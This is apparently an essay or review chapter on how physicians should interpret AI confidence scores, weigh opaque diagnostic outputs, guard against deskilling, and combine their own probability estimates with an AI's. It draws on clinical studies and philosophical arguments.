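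*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared a perfect signal of AI error with a realistic one. Its 210 participants judged whether an AI had placed the right piece in a puzzle that they could not fully see. They accepted 78 per cent of wrong placements when they saw the AI's ordinary messages. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece and, only where they knew the placement was wrong, an expression of doubt. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36 per cent, while participants still accepted 74 per cent of correct ones. But when the model's own uncertainty determined where the doubt appeared, participants deferred to it without making better decisions. The model's uncertainty detected errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

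Telling people that a score is unreliable may not improve their decisions. In experiments described in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants who learned that an AI was miscalibrated trusted it less, whether it was overconfident or underconfident. They then rejected too much good advice, and their decisions were no better overall. A physician who knows only that a score is "often wrong" can't correct it, because she doesn't know how often outputs with that score are right.

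Even an accurate score may not improve decisions if the person and the machine do poorly on the same cases. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but were no more accurate. They also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low, so relying on their own judgment did not help. A radiologist may have the same problem when a blurred scan lowers a program's confidence.

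### Clinicians and breast ultrasound

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a study of 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was right 81 per cent of the time. In the first stage with AI, they saw only its diagnosis. Later stages added the probability it gave each category, and then its estimate of the tumour's location. The researchers classed the AI's confidence as high when its highest probability was at least 90 per cent, and as low otherwise.

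Low confidence reduced clinicians' trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with images shown without a score. Clinicians also took longer over the low-confidence images. High confidence raised trust and agreement slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers still wrote in their summary that high confidence substantially increased trust. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), which covers the same 28 clinicians, reports no significant change in average trust when the AI added probabilities to its diagnosis. Average trust would hardly change if low scores reduced it and high scores raised it a little.

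Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence made diagnoses less accurate because clinicians relied on it too much, but their figures don't firmly support this. They report a small drop in accuracy with high confidence as significant and a much larger drop with low confidence as far from significant, which suggests an error in the numbers. They also didn't randomise the order of the stages. All the clinicians saw the diagnoses without scores first, so practice, tiredness or the added tumour locations could account for some of the differences. The finding that a low score makes clinicians more cautious is more reliable, but caution helps only if the AI is wrong more often when its score is low.

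### Why fewer overrides can mean worse decisions

Hospitals can easily count *overrides*, cases in which a physician decides against a system's recommendation. A high override rate may mean that physicians are ignoring good advice, so a fall in the rate can look like progress. For example, a system might make 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. For simplicity, we can assume that overriding a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, and overriding a right one to a wrong decision.

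| | Before scores | After scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of right recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 150 | 50 |
| Override rate | 20% | 6% |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 160 |

In this example, after the hospital introduces confidence scores, the override rate falls by more than two-thirds, but wrong decisions rise by 60 per cent because physicians accept 40 more right recommendations and 100 more wrong ones. A perfect physician would override all 200 wrong recommendations and no others, so the ideal override rate is 20 per cent rather than zero.

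Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that a framework using confidence scores reduced the override rate from 87.64 to 33.29 per cent. This sounds like a large change in physicians' behaviour, but no physician took part. The researchers had a language model called Qwen 2.5 produce diagnoses for 6,689 old records of patients with cardiovascular disease at a Boston hospital. A formula then gave each diagnosis a score:

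score = *a* × confidence + *b* × similarity + *c* × length

Here, confidence is the model's own rating of its certainty, and similarity is how closely the diagnosis matches the one in the patient's record. Diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters get the full score for length. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the model's own rating of how clear its explanation is. The researchers counted a diagnosis as overridden if its score was below a threshold.

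The formula can accept a diagnosis that barely resembles the correct one. When the model rates its own explanation as highly transparent, the weights are 0.50 for confidence, 0.30 for similarity and 0.20 for length, and the threshold is 0.55. A diagnosis with a confidence of 0.9, a similarity of only 0.2 and a length score of 1 gets 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.71, so it passes, mainly because of the model's confidence and the answer's length.

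The override rate was 87.64 per cent before the researchers adjusted the formula's settings and 33.29 per cent afterwards. A threshold of zero would have eliminated overrides without making any diagnosis more accurate. The researchers also report that the override rate was 99.3 per cent when confidence was between 70 and 79 per cent, but 1.7 per cent when it was 90 or more. Because confidence is part of the formula, this pattern is little evidence of whether a physician would have trusted those diagnoses.

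Yu and colleagues say they penalised accepting wrong diagnoses more heavily than overrides when they adjusted the thresholds. But their main measure was the override rate, not the accuracy of the diagnoses the formula accepted. The formula also requires the diagnosis from the patient's record to calculate similarity, which a physician seeing a new patient does not have. The researchers plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of real physicians.

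### How consistent the evidence is

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI, all published by May 2025 and with at least 30 participants. It therefore leaves out both trials by Qazi and colleagues, which were published later, and the studies from Dokkyo and by Rezaeian and colleagues, which were too small.

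Wrong advice made clinicians perform worse in nine of ten studies, the most consistent finding on performance. Results on how to prevent this are mixed. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations of the AI's output affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

Experience had mixed effects too. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts tend to accept less advice, which protects them from the AI's errors but also means they gain less when it is right. Whether this caution improves their decisions depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI.

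Only two of the 45 studies tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, on electrocardiograms, showing certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians performed worse when the AI showed high certainty. In the other, on chest X-rays, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts. This is too little evidence to establish when confidence scores help physicians.

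Thirty-three of the studies measured performance, but only five also measured both clinicians' attitudes to the AI and whether they followed its advice. If a score does not improve accuracy and researchers measured nothing else, they cannot tell whether clinicians ignored good advice or accepted bad advice. Clinicians might need to trust the system more in the first case and less in the second, so a hospital that sees only the accuracy figure does not know which to encourage.

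Most of the evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Only two studies took place in real clinics, and only three used language models. One followed clinicians over time, and none gave them feedback on how well they were using the AI. In practice, a physician may see over several months which outputs were right. Poelitz and colleagues cite research in which people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Physicians who use a system every day may therefore respond to its scores differently from study participants who see them for an hour.

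### Effects on the physician's own confidence

A score can affect care even if the physician's diagnosis stays the same. Suppose a physician is 60 per cent sure that a patient has pneumonia and plans to order another scan. A program suggests pneumonia with 95 per cent confidence, so the physician becomes 90 per cent sure and decides not to order the scan. A study that counted only correct diagnoses, or only agreement with the AI, would record no change. But if the program was overconfident, the patient has missed a scan that might have revealed a blood clot.

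*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. This makes it harder to rely on the AI appropriately, because a person choosing between her own judgement and the machine's needs to know how reliable each is. If the machine's confidence has already changed hers, she cannot use her own feeling of certainty as an independent check.

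Clinicians' own confidence also influences whether they follow the advice. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which clinicians who were less sure of their first decision were more likely to switch when the AI disagreed. This is sensible if the unsure clinicians are the most likely to be wrong, but harmful if a competent but hesitant physician gives up a correct diagnosis or an overconfident one ignores a correct warning. The review also found some evidence that clinicians become less confident after receiving wrong advice, so they may sense a problem even when they cannot identify the error.

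It may therefore help to improve people's judgement of their own reliability as well as the machine's. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of bringing people's self-confidence closer to their accuracy. After this calibration, people made better decisions with AI and in some respects relied on it more rationally. The research comes from human-computer interaction. To calibrate their confidence, physicians would need feedback on their past diagnoses. A radiologist might learn that when she feels 90 per cent sure there is no clot, she is right 80 per cent of the time.

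## Can a physician know something on a machine's word?

A physician who becomes 90 per cent sure of pneumonia because a program agreed with her may not know any more than she did before. Philosophers usually hold that a person knows something only if it is true and she has good enough grounds, or *justification*, for believing it. A physician who correctly guesses that a patient has a blood clot does not know it. If a machine's output gives her no better grounds than a guess, she needs more evidence before she prescribes a dangerous drug.

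### The argument from opacity

The sceptical case against relying on AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To know that a patient has a disease, a physician needs good reasons that bear on that patient.
2. An opaque system supplies a verdict without such reasons.
3. A physician who relies on that verdict alone therefore does not know that the patient has the disease.

The demand for reasons comes from ordinary practice. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* describes the expectation that medical professionals can trace the steps behind a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. A physician who diagnoses an embolism in the usual way can point to the patient's recent surgery, her fast pulse and a gap in the dye filling the artery on her scan.

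Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, call a system a black box if people can control its inputs and observe its outputs, but nobody can explain why an input leads to a particular output. Engineers built older medical programs by interviewing experts and writing their knowledge as "if, then" rules, so a user could retrace the rules behind a conclusion. A deep neural network instead passes its input through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, which may number in the millions. This simple arithmetic is the same in every network, so only a network's particular weights could explain a particular output. Grouping the weights into features may not help, because a feature might combine a patient's education, coffee consumption, hair colour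 and holidays in Italy.

Their main example is an imaginary patient called Mary. A network that predicts an aggressive type of breast cancer better than any human expert estimates her risk at 92 per cent, and she asks why it is so high. Her physician can tell her only that the network is very accurate and found a pattern in data about people like her.

Mary's physician may know that her risk is high even though he does not understand why. Bjerring and Busch do not conclude that he lacks this knowledge. They argue that a physician should, other things being equal, follow a system that outperforms every expert, just as a general practitioner should accept a specialist's reading of a brain scan. Their objection is that a patient who gets no explanation cannot make an informed choice. A sceptic needs the stronger claim that a physician's reasons must be medical ones that the physician can examine.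 Without that claim, the fact that a highly accurate network gave Mary a high score is a good reason to believe that she is at high risk.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London rejects that stronger claim. In a 2019 passage that Bjerring and Busch quote, he argues that opaque decisions are common in medicine, because researchers often do not know what causes a disease or how a treatment works. For example, a psychiatrist who has read the trials knows that lithium steadies the mood of many people with bipolar disorder, even though nobody has fully explained how.

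Bjerring and Busch reply that even when no one can explain how a drug works, a physician can tell a patient something useful about it, such as who took part in the trials and how large the effect was. They argue that a network with hundreds of variables may offer nothing comparable. But a hospital can ask for the same kind of information about a network, such as who was in its test data and how often the network was right about women over 60.

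Partial knowledge of a drug helps physicians foresee which patients will be exceptions. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium affects mood, but she knows that the kidneys remove it from the body, so she expects trouble in a patient whose kidneys are failing. Physicians rarely have such partial knowledge of a neural network, which makes it harder to predict which patients it will get wrong.

### Justification from a reliable process

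*Reliabilism* is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. A child who sees a dog knows it is there without knowing how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, they argue, staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even though nobody can follow the calculation.

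Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work by Durán and Formanek. Developers can check the system's answers against known solutions and real data, and can test whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an accident of its design. The other two signs are the system's record of success or failure in use and experts' judgment of its output. Durán and Jongsma give expert judgment particular weight, partly because reliability varies between hospitals. Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

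Some developers try to explain a black-box model's output with a second program, which might colour the parts of a scan that most affected the output. Durán and Jongsma object that a physician then needs a reason to believe the second program, whose workings she cannot follow either. They still count such explanations as a further sign of reliability. A 2023 randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, described in Hanhart and Zohar's *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), supports their caution. A systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image explanations recovered none of the loss, even though they visibly highlighted irrelevant parts of the images.

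A reliable process justifies only as much confidence as its record supports. The program that analysed the scan of the woman with chest pain is correct for 51 per cent of the patients it flags, so her physician cannot know from a flag that she has a clot. The physician may be able to know that the probability is about 51 per cent, which is well above the threshold for giving an anticoagulant.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief does not settle what to do. If a system detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, one physician may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both can appeal to the baby's safety. Their critics also had broader worries. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of the arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma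 write in *Response to our reviewers* that the most prominent worry the critics shared was about the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

### An unusual patient and a strange answer

Suppose a program is right about 950 of 1,000 test patients. Ten of the 1,000 had part of a lung removed in childhood, and the program is right about only four of those. A physician uses it on another patient with the same history. The program's accuracy is 95 per cent overall but 40 per cent for patients with that history, and a reliabilist has to decide which figure to use in judging its reliability in this case. This is a form of the reference-class problem. The narrower group is more relevant, but ten patients are too few for a firm estimate, and the developer may not have reported their results separately.

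In this case, the sceptic is right that the physician does not know whether the output is correct. London's reply does not help her, because a drug trial also justifies a treatment only for people reasonably like the participants. Reliabilism does not help either, because she has no good evidence that the process is reliable for this patient. The main problem is this lack of evidence rather than the program's opacity. Reading every step of the calculation might reveal that the program had misclassified a surgical scar as a clot, but it would not give her that evidence.

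When a program's diagnosis surprises a physician, the surprise reflects a low prior probability, and even an excellent record may not outweigh that. Suppose a program correctly classifies 99 per cent of patients with a rare disease and 99 per cent of those without it. It diagnoses the disease in a patient whose history and symptoms make the probability only 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such patients, the program would probably flag the one who has the disease, along with about 100 who do not. The diagnosis therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being right.

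The answer still raises the probability about a hundredfold, so she should not ignore it. If it came from a colleague, she would ask what he had noticed, and he might point to a small abnormality she had missed. An opaque program can't give her a lead like that, so she has to find other evidence, perhaps by ordering a test. Her medical knowledge can also give her reason to doubt the output. If dose-AI recommended three times the usual dose of chemotherapy, an oncologist would have good reason not to give it, because she knows such doses damage bone marrow. London's argument that physicians can act without knowing a mechanism doesn't require them to ignore the mechanisms they do know.

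### A laboratory test, a colleague and a machine

Physicians already rely on results that they cannot fully check. The table compares two familiar sources with an AI output.

| | Laboratory test | Colleague's opinion | AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a physician can question | The sample and the method | The colleague's reasons, at least in part | Often only the input, such as a blurred image |
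| Who vouches for it | The laboratory | The colleague, who must answer for it | The developer, the regulator and the hospital |
| Typical errors | Damaged samples and substances that interfere with the test | Slips due to tiredness or a personal blind spot | The same mistake about many patients of one kind |
| Warning signs | A damaged sample or an implausible value | Hesitation, or reasons that do not fit the patient | An implausible output, or a patient unlike those in the test data |

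A physician who does not understand a blood test can usually find someone who does. Laboratory staff know, for instance, that damaged blood cells leak potassium and produce a falsely high reading, so they can warn her about a damaged sample. Bjerring and Busch regard this access to people who understand the test as the main difference between a test and a black box.

Physicians also rely on colleagues who cannot always explain their judgments. A radiologist may be unable to say why a shadow looks malignant, and the education researchers Bearman and Ajjawi conclude from such cases that learners should practise working with opacity instead of trying to see inside the black box. Hanhart and Zohar answer that a physician can still question the radiologist, argue with her and hold her responsible. They add that physicians usually consult a colleague only when in doubt, whereas a program produces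 an output for every case.

How much a physician can question an AI output depends partly on the other evidence available. Hanhart and Zohar describe research by Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using AI in three departments of a teaching hospital. In one department, radiologists worked out how a conflicting output related to their own reading. They were reading chest CT scans, so they could scroll through neighbouring slices and compare earlier images. Radiologists in the other two departments accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it. Those reading a single X-ray of a hand, for example, had almost nothing to check it against.

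The pattern of errors also affects the value of a second opinion. If two radiologists each miss 10 per cent of clots, and their misses are independent, they both miss only 1 per cent. In practice they find some of the same scans difficult, so the figure is higher. But if a program misses 10 per cent of clots, a second opinion from a hospital that runs the same program on the same scans will miss the same 10 per cent.

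Hanhart and Zohar conclude that good average performance, regulatory clearance and adoption by a hospital do not justify relying on an output for an individual patient. Applied strictly, their argument would also rule out relying on drug trials and laboratory tests, which are validated on groups of patients too. Average performance is evidence about an individual when the physician has reason to think that the patient resembles the group. Their warning is stronger when it concerns the confidence score. A program can report 94 per cent confidence even when the patient, scanner or image quality falls outside its training data, and the physician cannot tell from the score that this has happened.

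### What a physician must know about a system

Second-order uncertainty, or doubt about a score itself, determines how much that score should change a physician's mind. A high score is evidence of disease only if, among similar patients, the ill receive it more often than the healthy. If a program gives 99 per cent to every patient with a certain surgical scar, ill or healthy, a physician cannot use that score to judge whether a patient with the scar is ill.

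She will usually be less sure than that about whether the program works. Suppose it gives a patient an 80 per cent probability of disease. The physician thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the program is calibrated for patients like this one. If it is not, she would put the probability of disease at 30 per cent. Her overall estimate is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

If she must decide at once, she should treat the patient as she would on a trustworthy score of 65 per cent, but she has more to gain from checking whether the program is calibrated for that patient. Suppose treatment helps an ill patient as much as it harms a healthy one, so the treatment threshold is a 50 per cent chance of illness. Treating 100 such patients would help 65 and harm 35, a net gain of 30. If the hospital could tell her which 70 of them the program was calibrated for, she would treat only those, helping 56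 and harming 14, a net gain of 42. If 65 per cent were a trustworthy score for every patient, checking would not change whom she treated.

Hanhart and Zohar compare what physicians need to know about an AI system with what they need to know about a drug. A prescriber need not know how a drug is made, but must know its uses, its harms and which patients should not take it. Similarly, a physician using an AI system needs to know which patients it was trained and tested on, what image conditions it needs and where it has failed before. She also needs to know how often scores like the one she receives have been right in her own hospital, and which information the program used. If the score already reflects a blood test and she raises her estimate again because of that test, she counts the same evidence twice.

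In one example, a 58-year-old has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years. IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the retina without a physician's review, finds no sign of diabetic eye disease. In its main trial, the program had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. But the trial deliberately included extra patients with the disease, and this patient's photograph is close to the lowest quality on which the developer validated the program.

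Using the clinic's own base rate corrects for the unusual mix of patients in the trial. If 20 per cent of similar patients at the clinic have the disease, a negative result lowers the probability to about 3 per cent. The poor photograph is harder to correct for. If sensitivity at that quality were only 60 per cent, the probability after a negative result would be about 10 per cent. A physician who does not know the sensitivity for poor photographs has a good reason to take another one.

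An individual physician cannot gather most of this information, so the hospital or developer has to provide it. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* points out that professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for AI-assisted decisions even when they cannot realistically question the output. Hanhart and Zohar propose that, before buying a system, hospitals ask what clinicians will be able to do if they doubt its output.

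### Whether the ability to check survives

A physician also needs enough skill to notice a wrong output, and she may lose that skill if a machine does much of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

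*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

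Before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025). Another study found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when a detector was running, which may explain the fall.

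The fall may have had other causes. The patients examined afterwards were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The effect remained after adjusting for sex and for whether patients were at least 60. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that the patients probably still differed in other ways, and that the article does not make clear whether patients were chosen at random to be examined without AI. The article also does not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. A comparison with centres that never introduced AI would have helped rule these out.

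The harm to patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). Endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after, which is too few to detect a modest change.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

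| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. Its later figure of 36.3 per cent suggests that some of the benefit lasted, but almost none of the gain remained after adjustment for differences between endoscopists. For the experienced group, the trial could not exclude a modest loss, since the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

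The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear after the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest polyps, which the Polish endoscopists may have been missing. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites as reassurance a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline after the introduction of AI. Pedersen and colleagues caution that endoscopists' skills may change over such a long period anyway.

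Trainees face a different risk. They may never acquire the skill, which Hanhart and Zohar call *never-skilling*. They see a similar pattern in the Norwegian trial, where inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI but did not keep the improvement. They propose that trainees record their own reading before they see the program's, except when a patient cannot wait. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. In a randomised trial they cite, which used written cases, clinicians did about equally well whether they saw the AI's assessment before or after making their own.

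## What should a physician conclude when the machine disagrees?

If a physician puts a patient's risk of disease at 20 per cent and a program puts it at 80, the right figure depends on the evidence behind each estimate. Settling on 50 is therefore usually wrong, even when both estimates are calibrated.

### Combining two probabilities

Suppose the base rate of the disease is 10 per cent. The physician has examined the patient and taken her history, and the program has analysed her scan. The two kinds of evidence are independent, which means that among ill patients a suspicious scan is equally common whether or not the history is suspicious, and the same is true among healthy patients. The calculation is again easiest in odds.

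1. The base rate is odds of 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9.
2. The physician's 20 per cent is odds of 1/4, so her evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25.
3. The program's 80 per cent is odds of 4, so the scan multiplied them by 36.
4. Together they give odds of 1/9 × 2.25 × 36 = 9.
5. As a probability, that is 9/10, or 90 per cent.

The combined figure is higher than either estimate because both are evidence for the disease. This includes the physician's 20 per cent, which is low but twice the base rate. Counting 10,000 patients gives the same result if findings like the physician's occur in 45 per cent of ill patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones, and scans like this one occur in 36 per cent of the ill and 1 per cent of the healthy.

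| | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| With the physician's findings | 450 | 1,800 | 20% |
| With the program's finding | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| With both | 162 | 18 | 90% |

If the physician had said 5 per cent, half the base rate, her evidence would count against the disease. The combined odds would then be about 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 65 per cent.

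This changes if the physician and the program used the same evidence. Suppose the program had her notes as well as the scan, and weighed everything correctly. The probability is then 80 per cent, whether she says 20 or 5, because the program has already taken into account everything in her estimate. Multiplying by her factor of 2.25 would count her findings twice.

Partial overlap is more common. The physician may have looked at the scan too, and her factor of 2.25 may combine a worrying scan (4.5) with a reassuring history (0.5). If the program saw only the scan, the history is the only new evidence, and the odds fall from 4 to 2, a probability of 67 per cent. The same pair of estimates can therefore lead to 90, 80 or 67 per cent, depending on which evidence they share. Averaging suits a different problem, in which equally good readers look at the same evidence and their random errors tend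 to cancel out.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well physicians combine such estimates. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford. Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions, which were the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Some radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The researchers counted a finding as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 50 per cent, so accuracy in this study means agreement with experts.

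The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18 per cent closer to the AI's on average, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4 per cent. The AI made the radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the scale. A statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates reached an AUROC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's did not.

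Agarwal and colleagues trace the missed gain to two errors. They describe a radiologist's final estimate with the formula

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's factor) + *d* × log(own odds)

where the AI's factor is the amount by which its evidence multiplies the odds, such as the 36 above. With independent evidence, *b* and *d* should both be 1. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight, an error the researchers call *automation neglect*. A radiologist with these weights who started at 20 per cent and saw the AI's 80 would finish at about 43 per cent, even further from 90 than the plain average.

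The radiologists' other error was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, though both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability of disease at 50 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30 per cent from the same shadow. Because 30 is above the base rate of 10 per cent, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate to 59 per cent. But if the AI judges such shadows better than she does and she knows nothing else about the patient, she should lower her estimate towards 30. The radiologists' actual estimates rose on average when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, where correct updating would have lowered them.

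Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but never by itself moves an estimate in the wrong direction, whereas ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the physician's can. In 22.5 per cent of readings, the AI's score pointed in one direction on its own and in the opposite direction once the researchers allowed for what the radiologist had seen. The AI made radiologists less accurate in those readings.

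Automation neglect is compatible with the evidence of automation bias, because people can give good advice too little weight and bad advice too much. The experiments on automation bias used deliberately wrong advice, which deserved almost no weight. The radiologists here also had little chance to learn, since they saw 50 example cases beforehand and the AI was an academic model from 2019.

Later research gives clearer evidence of the first error than of the second. In the experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people also gave too little weight to AI recommendations when updating their beliefs. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a radiologist's experience and unaided accuracy do not reliably predict who benefits from the AI. However, Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

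Radiologists may also give AI more weight as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the findings were reliable, or they may have stopped checking them. We cannot tell which from the agreement rates, though patient mortality did not change.

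### Peers and second opinions

Philosophers debate a simpler version of the problem. In an example by David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Christensen holds that both should become much less sure, a position called *conciliationism*. Thomas Kelly has defended the opposing *steadfast* view, that the friend who added correctly still has good grounds for her answer despite the other's slip. The steadfast view is little use to a physician in the middle of a disagreement, because a confident misreading of a scan feels just like a correct one.

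Both views concern *peers*, who have the same evidence and are equally reliable. A program is rarely a physician's peer. It may read X-rays better than she does but have no information about the patient's cough. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting melanoma, some clinicians compared AI to a more expert colleague and others to a peer or a less expert one. Some patients in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* denied that AI gives a second opinion. One said its advice was like data from a heart monitor, because only another doctor could take moral responsibility for an opinion.

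In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a compromise called the "rule of disagreement", in which an AI gives the second opinion. The physician in charge can go ahead if the AI agrees with her, but consults another physician if it disagrees. This would save a lot of work. The radiologists in the embolism study agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's positive findings and 97 per cent of its negative ones. At those rates, if a program flagged 100 of every 1,000 scans, radiologists would disagree with it on 16 of the flagged scans and 27 of the others, so a second physician would read 43 scans instead of 1,000.

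The rule does not help with errors that the physician and the AI share. It also works only if the AI answers without seeing the physician's answer, which it may otherwise repeat. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had a language model diagnose written cases either before or after clinicians gave their own answers. The model's list of diagnoses was meant to be independent. But in a sample of 58 cases, it included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first.

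Asking the model to reconsider is not a substitute for consulting a second physician. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?", with no new information, changed more diagnoses from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. The paper recommends that a physician who disagrees with a system first check the inputs, look for missing information, and confirm that the system is meant for this kind of patient. She should then seek a second opinion or use another method if the stakes justify it. Checking first takes less effort than calling a colleague every time, and some disagreements will come from a wrong entry in the record.

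A disagreement can be useful when the physician can see the evidence behind the machine's output. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 clinicians a system that displayed a patient's risk over time and the factors behind it. Disagreeing with the system often led them to reflect rather than lose trust in it, and senior clinicians actively tested its logic. However, their confidence rose while their accuracy stayed about the same.

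### When to override

A physician has a good reason to override a system if she has information about the patient that the system was not given. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, which is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. An AI given only the X-ray cannot make that distinction.

The treatment threshold determines how strong the extra information has to be. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80 per cent probability of a clot, but the physician finds an old scan with the same shadow on it. The old scan would have to divide the odds of a clot by more than 36 to bring the probability below the 10 per cent threshold for an anticoagulant, but only by more than 4 to bring it below the 50 per cent threshold for a clot-dissolving drug. The scan could therefore justify withholding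 the clot-dissolving drug but not the anticoagulant.

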